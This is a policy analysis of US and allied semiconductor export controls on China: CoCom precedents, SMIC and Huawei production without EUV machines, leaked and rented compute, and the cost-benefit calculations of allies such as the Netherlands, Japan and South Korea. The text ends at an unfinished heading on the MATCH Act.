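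According to the white paper, Soviet officials believed that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years of development. But this case shows the value of keeping military secrets more than the value of controlling exports. For weapons research in general, the white paper estimates that Western technology cut up to two years from advanced projects and up to five from early ones. It also reports that the total time needed to put an advanced weapon into service stayed about the same. Moscow used what it gained to build more sophisticated weapons, so the West was harmed more by better Soviet weapons than by earlier ones.

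The only major attempt to put a money value on the controls was a 1985 study for the Defense Department. Its experts picked out 79 militarily important applications from a set of about 2,000 export licence applications, mostly rejected ones for the Soviet bloc. They estimated that approving those 79 would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years and cost NATO a similar amount in extra defence spending. The National Academies panel was unconvinced, because the study had not examined whether the Soviet Union could get the technology elsewhere or make use of it, and the department did not provide the supporting data when asked. A more useful finding may be that only about 4 percent of the applications seemed militarily important, which suggests that a short list of controls would have achieved most of what CoCom could achieve.

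### Is China a harder target?

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2025, argues that controls on China will work less well than CoCom did. The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted but could not use it well. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have shown that they can absorb foreign technology and improve on it, as in solar panels and batteries. They can also steal designs through cyberattacks and rent computing power abroad, which Soviet agents could not do. China's neighbours and customers have much more trade to lose than CoCom's members did. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, whereas today each government announces its own controls, so Chinese firms have been able to stockpile equipment between an American announcement and an allied one.

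The article is right that China absorbs technology better than the Soviet Union did, but this counts both for and against the controls. A factory that can't use a machine loses little by not getting it. If central planning was the main thing holding the Soviet Union back, CoCom had little left to deny, and its modest results are a poor guide to how an embargo affects a country that could use the machines. China loses more than the Soviet Union did from each machine it fails to get, but it also gains more from each one that gets through and is better at building replacements. CoCom's record cannot show which effect is larger.

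Chipmaking tools also have fewer suppliers than most goods on CoCom's lists did. Soviet buyers could turn to French firms as well as Toshiba for propeller machinery, and Sweden and Switzerland, which stayed outside CoCom, made some of the products on its lists. Only ASML makes EUV machines. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas accepts that America's position in chipmaking inputs looks strong but warns that a large market share can be a "mirage" chokepoint. A monopoly on a tool gives a government power over a rival only if the rival needs what the tool makes, and Chinese firms might redesign the product or reach the same military end another way. His warning applies more to AI in general than to the most advanced chips, which are hard to make in quantity without EUV.

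Chipmaking tools also need maintenance and software updates from their makers, so a government can still deny a capability after the machine arrives. Washington has asked ASML to stop servicing some machines in China, although ASML's contracts require it to service them, and has discussed similar limits with Japan. The need for servicing is not entirely new. The Office of the Secretary of Defense noted that the middlemen who smuggled equipment to the Soviet Union sometimes installed and serviced it. Huawei has hired former employees of ASML and other toolmakers, some of whom may know how to keep the machines running. But ASML's engineers would be harder to replace than a middleman's technicians, and a tool is less useful if it slowly breaks down instead of working for decades.

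In 1987 the National Academies panel considered a complete embargo impossible except for very expensive items that exist in small numbers, such as supercomputers. EUV machines fit that description better than almost anything CoCom controlled. Companies make AI chips by the million, and a smuggler can carry several in a shoebox, so the closer precedent for them is the integrated circuit. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, trading companies may have been shipping as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year to the Soviet bloc in the mid-1980s.

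## What the chip controls have done to China's capabilities

The controls have held China back most in chipmaking, less in computing power and least in the quality of its AI models. Chinese factories have no EUV machines, and Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese companies have obtained a lot of foreign computing power, legally and illegally, and their best models are only months behind the best American ones. Critics argue that the controls have strengthened China's own suppliers. If so, some of the setback will be temporary.

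### Chipmaking without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The wavelength of their light is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits a pattern into several parts and prints them one after another on the same layer. Every extra exposure takes up machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others. SMIC therefore gets fewer wafers from each machine, spends more on each wafer and loses more of its chips to defects.

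Engineers often compare manufacturing processes by how many transistors fit into a square millimetre. In a 2026 study of Huawei's AI chips, Epoch AI gives 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production and 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20 percent denser. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030, and thinks China probably won't have its own EUV machines before then. SMIC is still improving, though. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that had denser circuits than before but was much less efficient than foreign rivals.

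SMIC is also expanding. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is building its own factories, some of which are outside the export controls. According to *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), Huawei aims to make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale at its Shenzhen plants as early as this year.

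The share of SMIC's chips that work, called the yield, is harder to find out. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre yields are below TSMC's, especially for large chips such as AI processors. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin it. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but with the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would.

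This probably explains a change in Huawei's designs. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, joined two dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. For the Ascend 950, its flagship of 2026, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that would raise the yield from about 18 percent to 35 percent. But smaller dies hold fewer circuits, and CFR points out that the 950 has less processing power than the 910C. Part of the controls' effect is therefore a worse chip, which counting chips would not show.

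### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

In 2025 Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. CFR assumed 800,000, which it intended as a large overestimate, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make about that many, four times Lutnick's figure. However, many of those chips contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the total is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make by themselves.

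For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each of its sources of memory could support.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
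| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and the average Nvidia chip performs more than six times as many operations per second. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, it produces only 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software uses the hardware less efficiently.

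Chinese companies had time to prepare for the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, and they stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. A third of Huawei's estimated output this year, or 510,000 chips, uses stockpiled or smuggled memory. These chips provide about two fifths of the output's total computing power because most of them are the stronger 910C.

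Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. CXMT is expanding fast, so Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives an overall gap of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. This comparison leaves out chips like the 950PR that don't use high-bandwidth memory, and the overall gap is about two thirds smaller when measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing power.

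Smuggling memory could help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion in 2028 to smuggle in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese factories, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Analysts disagree about whether memory is the main bottleneck. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, give more weight to SMIC's shortage of manufacturing capacity. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that 20,000 wafers a month, a third of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for 2026, could be enough for several million AI chips a year. But SMIC also has to make phone processors, and smaller chip designers may struggle to get capacity even if Huawei does not. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists lithography equipment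 and memory among the hard bottlenecks, and the controls restrict China's access to both.

Huawei is trying to compensate for its weak lithography by stacking two layers of circuits on top of each other. It says the method fits 54 percent more transistors into the area of its 2026 phone chip. AI chips are much larger and hotter, so Huawei does not plan to use the method in them until 2030. The controls do not cover most of the tools that join the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such tools, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

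Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, a report in Chinese state media, says that Huawei has also brought forward the next chip in the series, the Ascend 960DT, which should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Epoch AI had estimated that Huawei was three to four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip. An earlier launch would narrow that lag slightly but would not give Huawei any more memory.

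### Where China's computing power came from

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about 460,000 that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia and AMD.

| Period | Main chips | Legal purchases (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the October 2022 rules | A100 | 63,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 155,000 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 and AMD's MI308X | 245,000 |

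About 86 percent of this computing power arrived after the United States had supposedly closed the market. The early rules mostly changed which chips Nvidia sold to China. That still had an effect, because H100s would have given Chinese companies almost seven times as much computing power as the same number of H20s, though the companies might have bought fewer of the more expensive chip.

ChinaTalk made its estimate before any H200s arrived. About 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November. Each counts as about one H100-equivalent, so they would more than double China's legal purchases if Beijing let them all in.

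**Huawei's purchases from TSMC may be the largest leak in the controls so far.** According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. Estimates of the number of dies range from over 2 million to nearly 3 million. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use one die each, and 650,000 of the 910C, which use two. These chips needed about 1.9 million dies in total, so TSMC could have supplied them all, even with some losses in packaging. They amount to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with estimates for smuggled chips of 452,000 from ChinaTalk and 660,000 from Epoch AI.

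Smuggling also grew quickly, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimates. Part of the increase came from the newer chips being more powerful. Two cases account for about nine tenths of the known total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves some 50,000 chips that Megaspeed imported but that do not seem to be in its data centres. Both were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate. If they are true, stopping a few large operations would reduce smuggling much more than catching people with chips in their luggage.

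The largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate is computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, at about 1 million H100-equivalents. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, and the biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Most of this renting was legal until the November 2026 rule. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs because of communication delays, but the distance to China should matter little if all the chips in a training run are in one place.

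Chips from Chinese companies other than Huawei come to only about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If TSMC made all of Huawei's dies, more than 90% of the computing power available to China came from foreign factories or those companies' foreign data centres. SMIC probably made some of the dies, so the true share may be lower. Still, China has a lot of computing power but has produced little of it without foreign help, which suggests that the controls on tools have worked much better than the controls on chips.

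### The gap with and without the H200

In December 2025, two American think tanks estimated how much computing power China would gain from sales of the H200 chip. One of them, the Institute for Progress (IFP), compared the AI computing power that the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026. It estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China if there were no exports and no smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted.

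The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia's newest chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which makes them much faster, while the H200 cannot. The American lead grows as AI companies use more 4-bit arithmetic. The ranges also reflect uncertainty about how many H200s China would want. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports IFP's estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if nobody stopped it.

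CFR compared the two leading companies, Nvidia and Huawei, rather than the two countries. It estimated that if Nvidia made 6.75 million chips in 2026 and Huawei made between 1 million and 2 million, Huawei would produce at most about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. It also estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could make annually until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split those chips equally and each put its share in one place, each would have a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

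Rhodium Group's newer scenarios, published on 2 December 2026, compare all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

| Study | What it compares | Strict controls | Looser controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Computing power from chips made in 2026 | 21–49 to 1 | 1.2–6.7 to 1 |
| CFR | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | At least 25 to 1 | China gains two to three years |
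| Rhodium Group | All available computing power in 2027 | 12 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | All available computing power in 2030 | 5–17 to 1 | 3–5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group's ratios are lower mainly because they cover the whole stock of chips, including those that leaked to China in earlier years. In its strict scenario, Washington stops the H200 sales, smuggling and unregulated renting. In its looser one, Chinese firms rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. By 2030, the American lead depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production. Strict controls with fast Chinese expansion give the same 5 to 1 lead as looser controls with slow expansion.

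The sales have turned out much smaller than CFR assumed. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. Tang and Tran cite a similar figure, which they say is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make this year. One million H200s would also exceed Huawei's output, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents. But Washington approved fewer than a million, Beijing let in only a small part of those, and Nvidia has now stopped shipping. So far, 2026 has been closer to the strict estimates.

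### Why Chinese models are still close

As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run), are some months behind. The full gap may be larger, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, the lag in public models is far smaller than Huawei's lag of three to four years in chips.

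Some arithmetic helps explain the difference. CFR reports that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If a Chinese company has equally good methods but only 1/k of the leader's computing power, it can train today what the leader trained log(k)/log(4.2) years ago.

| Chinese company's computing power compared with the leader's | Lag |
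|---|---|
| One half | 6 months |
| One quarter | 1 year |
| One seventh | 1 year and 4 months |
| One twenty-fifth | 2 years and 3 months |

A company six months behind is therefore doing as well as if it had half the leader's computing power. China as a whole has much less than half of America's computing power. But, as RAND explains, it can concentrate its chips on a few projects, and clever methods can make up for some of the remaining shortage. Chinese companies also benefit from published research and can train on chips they buy, smuggle or rent.

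Chipmaking tools are easier to deny than AI models. An EUV machine weighs about 165 tons and comes from a single company. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which is mostly critical of the controls, accepts that they can work for chipmaking equipment because it is heavy and difficult to transport, install and maintain. A factory without the machine can't make the chips it would have made with it, but this takes years to affect AI companies because they can use stockpiled and leaked chips. The current quality of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence about whether controls on tools work.

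Chinese companies do complain about shortages of chips for training. AI Frontiers reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* quotes Securities Times, an official Chinese financial newspaper, as saying that chips like the H100 and H200 are still better suited to heavy training work.

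Chip shortages probably do more to limit how many people can use Chinese models. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by limiting supply or raising costs. Reports of idle Chinese data centres make it hard to say how much adoption the shortage has prevented.

The effect is clearer outside China. By mid-2025, AI Frontiers could find only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips abroad. It was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. Companies outside China build their AI data centres overwhelmingly with Western chips. Better Chinese models could eventually weaken this effect. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that each useful model gives Chinese cloud companies more work and more reason to do it on Chinese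 chips.

### The case that the controls backfire

Critics think this lead is temporary and that the controls are helping to end it. Their first argument is that lost sales can mean less research and fewer advances later. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) cites estimates that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before October 2022. In *Decoupling Risks*, a study for the think tank ITIF, Long (2025) modelled a complete break in the chip trade with China and estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. The actual controls cover much less trade.

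Suppliers in other countries may also take the business. The most direct evidence comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares data on the controls that the United States imposed alone on particular goods with monthly trade figures for the same goods from other countries in the production chain.

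American chip exports fell significantly after the controls, while exports of chipmaking tools from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that controls by one country may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them. Similarly, in a survey described in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), 82 percent of American firms with delayed export licences said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. These firms want faster licences, so they have a reason to stress the competition.

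A Chinese supplier that takes the order gains income and a customer to learn from. SMIC is one beneficiary. American sanctions have given it a captive AI market, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter, and its profit nearly tripled. In the third quarter its revenue reached $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026).

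Huawei's software may benefit in the same way. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years pushing it to its limits and reporting problems. Epoch AI thinks export controls could start a similar process at Huawei by moving more Chinese work onto its chips. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has said he is leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies in an effort to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028 (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*).

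China might also find a better technology while looking for a substitute. In 2025 a team at Peking University announced a transistor made from new materials. It said the transistor could run 40 percent faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices while using 10 percent less energy. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* warns that such work could surprise and destabilise the Western industry. A laboratory transistor is far from mass production, but a few successes of this kind could matter more than years of delay.

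Wessner (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. He accepts that controls can delay China's progress but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership on their own, so the United States should combine narrow restrictions with sustained investment at home.

### Why the case is weaker than it looks

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence that the controls have harmed research at 30 leading American and allied chip companies. It examined the companies' research spending, patents and executives' calls with investors since 2017. The AI boom may have hidden some harm, which would then become visible only when the boom ends.

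CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* adds that lost revenue matters less than companies' positions relative to their competitors. A control that costs an American toolmaker 5 percent of its research budget can still increase the toolmaker's lead if its Chinese rival loses more. According to the article, the greater danger is that foreign companies will take the sales American companies lose, which makes the Joint Research Centre's findings more important.

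Those findings mainly support acting with allies. They cover only the short-term effects of measures that the United States took alone. When a Chinese factory buys a Dutch machine, denial has failed, but a Chinese toolmaker has also lost a sale, so the purchase does not support the claim that the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency. Some of the rise in exports may also have come from stockpiling, since Chinese chipmakers were buying from all suppliers while they could. CSIS's study of toolmakers found that the three largest American companies also increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024.

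China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls, which weakens the claim that they caused it. A Chinese government plan from 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking tools, including that Chinese suppliers provide 30 percent of the equipment for 14- to 20-nanometre chips before 2025. The state's "Big Fund" invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, three years before ZTE lost access to American chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* lists the $47.5 billion chip fund of May 2024 as China's third round of state-led investment in a decade, so even this large response to the controls continued an older policy.

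Chinese companies also lost help from foreign toolmakers. Until October 2022, these toolmakers could train SMIC's engineers, solve problems in its advanced factories and sell parts to Chinese toolmakers. Industry sources told CSIS that some of the foreign toolmakers also did research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Any comparison with a world without controls should assume that this help would have continued for several more years.

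CSIS found that Chinese toolmakers supplied between 10 and 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, and that nearly all of what they supplied was for older chips. They have grown since then, but American Affairs warns that increasing secrecy makes their progress harder than ever to assess. If they have grown much faster than the 2023 figures suggest, the argument that the controls have backfired is stronger than CSIS thought in 2024.

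CSIS concludes that the ZTE case made a "massive impression" on Chinese political and business leaders and that the controls increased their desire for Chinese tools, but it distinguishes this desire from the ability to act on it. Before 2022, controls increased that desire but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy foreign parts and expertise. The 2022 and 2023 rules cut off much of that supply. The weaker early controls may therefore have hastened China's progress more than the later ones.

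### Delay minus progress hastened

The net effect of the controls is the delay they cause minus the time they save. Suppose that China would have made 3-nanometre chips in large numbers in 2027 without the controls, and that the lack of EUV machines delays this by six years but extra money and more loyal customers save two. China would then reach that point in 2031, a net delay of four years. An observer in 2031 would see only the date. A supporter who counted only the six years lost and a critic who counted only the two years saved would both misstate the net effect.

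Whether the controls have delayed China's progress more than they have hastened it probably depends on the technology. For extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the delay is much larger than any speedup, since China was already planning to build its own machines before the controls and still has none in production. For simpler tools, Chinese suppliers were already close enough to win customers, so the controls may have hastened as much progress as they delayed. For AI models, both effects look small so far.

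Most studies cover either how Chinese firms are doing under the controls or how they might have done without them, but not both. AI Frontiers describes what SMIC might have become with EUV machines, and Epoch AI measures how far Huawei is behind without estimating how much of the gap the controls caused. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) come closer to showing cause and effect by comparing Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms. They find that listing a firm significantly reduces its revenue, employment and assets. But a listed firm's lost sales may go to another Chinese firm, in which case China loses less than the firm does.

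CSIS's study of toolmakers concludes that the controls have helped Chinese firms in some ways and at some times, and hindered them in others. Neither it nor any of the other studies expresses either effect in years or calculates the net effect. Huawei's output in 2027 should provide better evidence, because by then Huawei will have used up its stockpiled memory and probably its TSMC dies.

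## How much cost allies will bear under each standard

Denial works only while every important supplier refuses to sell, so the chip controls depend on how long the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea will go along with them. Each government will accept only so much lost trade, retaliation and political strain to keep a control in place, and how much it has reason to accept depends on whether the control aims to coerce or to deny. Allies that join a coercive campaign accept these burdens for a while in the hope of a settlement, whereas a denial campaign has to be worth the burdens every year it continues.

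### When a coercive measure is worth joining

An ally has reason to join a coercive campaign if

chance of a concession × value of the concession > yearly cost × expected duration.

Suppose a concession would be worth €40 billion to the ally, and the sanctions cost it €2 billion a year. These numbers and those in the next example are invented. If the campaign has a 30 percent chance of success, the expected gain is €12 billion, which would justify six years of costs. If the chance is only 10 percent, which is how often UN sanctions coerced effectively, the expected gain is €4 billion, and the ally should join only if it expects the campaign to end within two years.

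Once the campaign is under way, the ally can't recover what it has already spent, so it only has to decide whether to pay for another year. Another year costs €2 billion and a concession is worth €40 billion, so continuing is worthwhile if the chance of a concession during that year is above 5 percent (2 ÷ 40). That chance probably falls over time, because the targets that care least give in first. An ally that joins for a year or two and then drops out may therefore be acting sensibly.

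The formula overstates the benefit of joining because it credits the ally with the coalition's whole chance of success. If the other members would have had a 25 percent chance without the ally, the ally adds only 5 percentage points, worth €2 billion, or a single year's costs. Every member of a large coalition can make this calculation and decide to let the others bear the costs.

But an ally's losses can help a coercive campaign. The target has to guess how long the senders will persist, and it learns more from a government that lets its own exporters lose €2 billion a year than from speeches. If the ally values a concession at €40 billion, and its visible losses raise the chance of one from 30 to 40 percent, the expected gain is €4 billion. The losses can also have the opposite effect, since exporters who complain loudly may convince the target that the coalition will soon break up.

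### When denial is worth joining

A denial control is not meant to produce a settlement, so an ally cannot justify several years of losses by one large gain at the end. Each year's benefits have to justify that year's losses. The ally's sacrifice also has no value as a signal. Keeping a lithography machine out of Shanghai denies China the same capability whether ASML loses the sale or sells the machine to a factory in Arizona. A government that wants denial should therefore try to keep its allies' costs as low as possible.

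The ally's decision also matters much more than in most coercive campaigns, because if the only maker of a machine resumes sales, the other members have given up theirs for nothing.

In the next example, a group of countries withholds a tool from a rival. The benefit to the group starts at 5 a year and falls by 1 each year as the rival finds substitutes. The ally that makes the tool gets half the benefit but bears the whole cost of 2 a year.

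| Year | Benefit to the group | Ally's half | Ally's result after its cost of 2 | Group's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The ally breaks even in year two and loses from year three. The group still gains in year three, breaks even in year four and loses from year five. The ally therefore has good reason to leave in year three, and its partners would be justified in being angry, even though everyone agrees on the facts.

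Several things would change the ally's decision.

| Change | Ally's result in years 1 to 5 | First year of loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 | 3 |
| Partners pay the ally 1 a year | +1.5, +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 | 5 |
| A narrower control halves the cost and denies a fifth less | +1, +0.6, +0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 4 |
| The ally takes the threat more seriously and values its part at 70 percent of the group's benefit | +1.5, +0.8, +0.1, −0.6, −1.3 | 4 |
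| The rival finds substitutes half as fast | +0.5, +0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5 | 4 |

Compensation works best here because it splits the cost in the same proportion as the benefit. The ally and the group then want to stop in the same year. Under the narrower control, the group also gains 7 over the five years instead of 5, even though the rival gets more of what it wants.

The partners could instead punish the ally for leaving. A penalty of more than 0.5 would keep it in the group in year three, and one of more than 1.5 would do so in year five, when the group loses more from the control than it gains. Partners who have to pay for the ally's cooperation will stop once it is no longer worth the money, but partners who rely on threats have less reason to notice that the control has become a net loss.

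In practice, governments do not know the figures in the second column. An ally that doubts the figures will want to leave earlier, and the partner with the most intelligence about the rival may also have the most reason to exaggerate.

### Small costs that fall on a few

Research on sanctions finds that senders usually lose little. Hufbauer and colleagues rate the cost to the sender from 1 (a net gain) to 4 (a major loss), and give most cases a 1 or a 2. Felbermayr and colleagues also consider the typical cost low. Costs have been low mostly because large economies have tended to sanction smaller ones.

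Losses vary within a coalition because its members trade different amounts with the target country. When Western governments restricted trade with Russia in 2014, Germany had far more exports at stake than the United States. Even a measure with a low average cost across the coalition can therefore be expensive for one member.

The cost is still more concentrated for chipmaking tools. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state media report that draws on ASML's accounts, puts the company's 2025 sales to Chinese customers at about €9.52 billion. That is less than 1 percent of the Netherlands' yearly economic output, and the country would lose less than the full amount because foreign suppliers make many of the parts. But those sales were 29.1 percent of the total for ASML, the largest Dutch company. The cost might look modest as a share of national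 income, but a trade minister hears from the company, its suppliers and the region around its factories.

### What the Netherlands has accepted

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and has controlled exports of some DUV machines since 2023. In March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, gave parliament three reasons for the new controls: to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, to avoid unwanted dependence on other countries, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. None of these is a demand China could meet, so the Dutch government was also pursuing denial. Stan (2026) notes in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the Dutch criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced their own that year and have tightened them several times since.

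The controls have not yet cost ASML much, so this is weaker evidence of a high tolerance for cost than it looks. China provided only about 14 percent of ASML's sales in 2022, and that share roughly doubled after the controls began. Chinese chipmakers that could not buy the best machines bought many older ones, partly to stockpile them. ASML would have sold more without the controls, but a company whose Chinese business is booming does not put much pressure on its government. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026.

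ASML's income from servicing and upgrading machines it has already sold is also at stake. It came to €8.19 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of the company's total sales, though only part of that came from China.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan justified its 2023 controls much as the Netherlands did, saying that it wanted to prevent military use of its technology. Tokyo Electron, its largest toolmaker, was more exposed to China than ASML was, making more than 40 percent of its sales there in the year to March 2025. It too benefited from the rush to buy older equipment.

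Dutch and Japanese rules on maintenance are looser than the American ones. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, even when their governments would now refuse a licence to export the same machine. The two companies keep full-time staff in these factories to calibrate tools and replace parts.

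South Korea is exposed differently, mainly through the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix have in China. Estimates have put Samsung's plant in Xi'an at about 40 percent of its flash memory output, and SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi at a similar share of its output of DRAM, the working memory of computers. The plants need a steady supply of foreign tools and parts. The companies' sales to China are a smaller problem, though they made up roughly a quarter of SK Hynix's total sales in 2024 and a broadly similar share of Samsung's.

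South Korea enforces some export controls of its own, but has put much of its effort into winning exemptions for these plants. Washington gave the two companies one-year permissions in October 2022 and open-ended ones a year later. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the open-ended permissions at the end of the year, and it then approved shipments for 2026 only. Like the narrower control in the example, these exemptions spare the ally most of its cost, and the machines stay in factories that a Korean company runs. But one-year permissions make it hard to plan factories that will run for twenty years.

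### Chinese retaliation

China has mostly harmed these allies as bystanders or in disputes over other issues. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its list of controlled machines, China announced that exporters would need licences to ship gallium and germanium to any country. Reiners (2026) notes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that China imposed rare earth controls in 2025 in response to American trade measures, but they also hurt European companies.

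The Netherlands has since seen more clearly what a direct dispute with China might involve. In September 2025 its government issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. The dispute was about control of a company, not exports to China, but it showed how quickly a shortage of cheap chips can put pressure on the Dutch government.

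In 2024 Chinese officials also reportedly warned Japan of severe retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, and Toyota feared for its supply of minerals. South Korea has reason to be cautious because in 2017 China punished Korean businesses over Seoul's decision to accept an American missile-defence system.

An ally therefore has to add the expected cost of retaliation to its lost sales. If the ally in the example saw a one-in-ten chance each year that staying in the group would bring retaliation costing 5, its expected yearly cost would rise from 2 to 2.5. It would then break even in year one and lose from year two onward.

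### The MATCH Act

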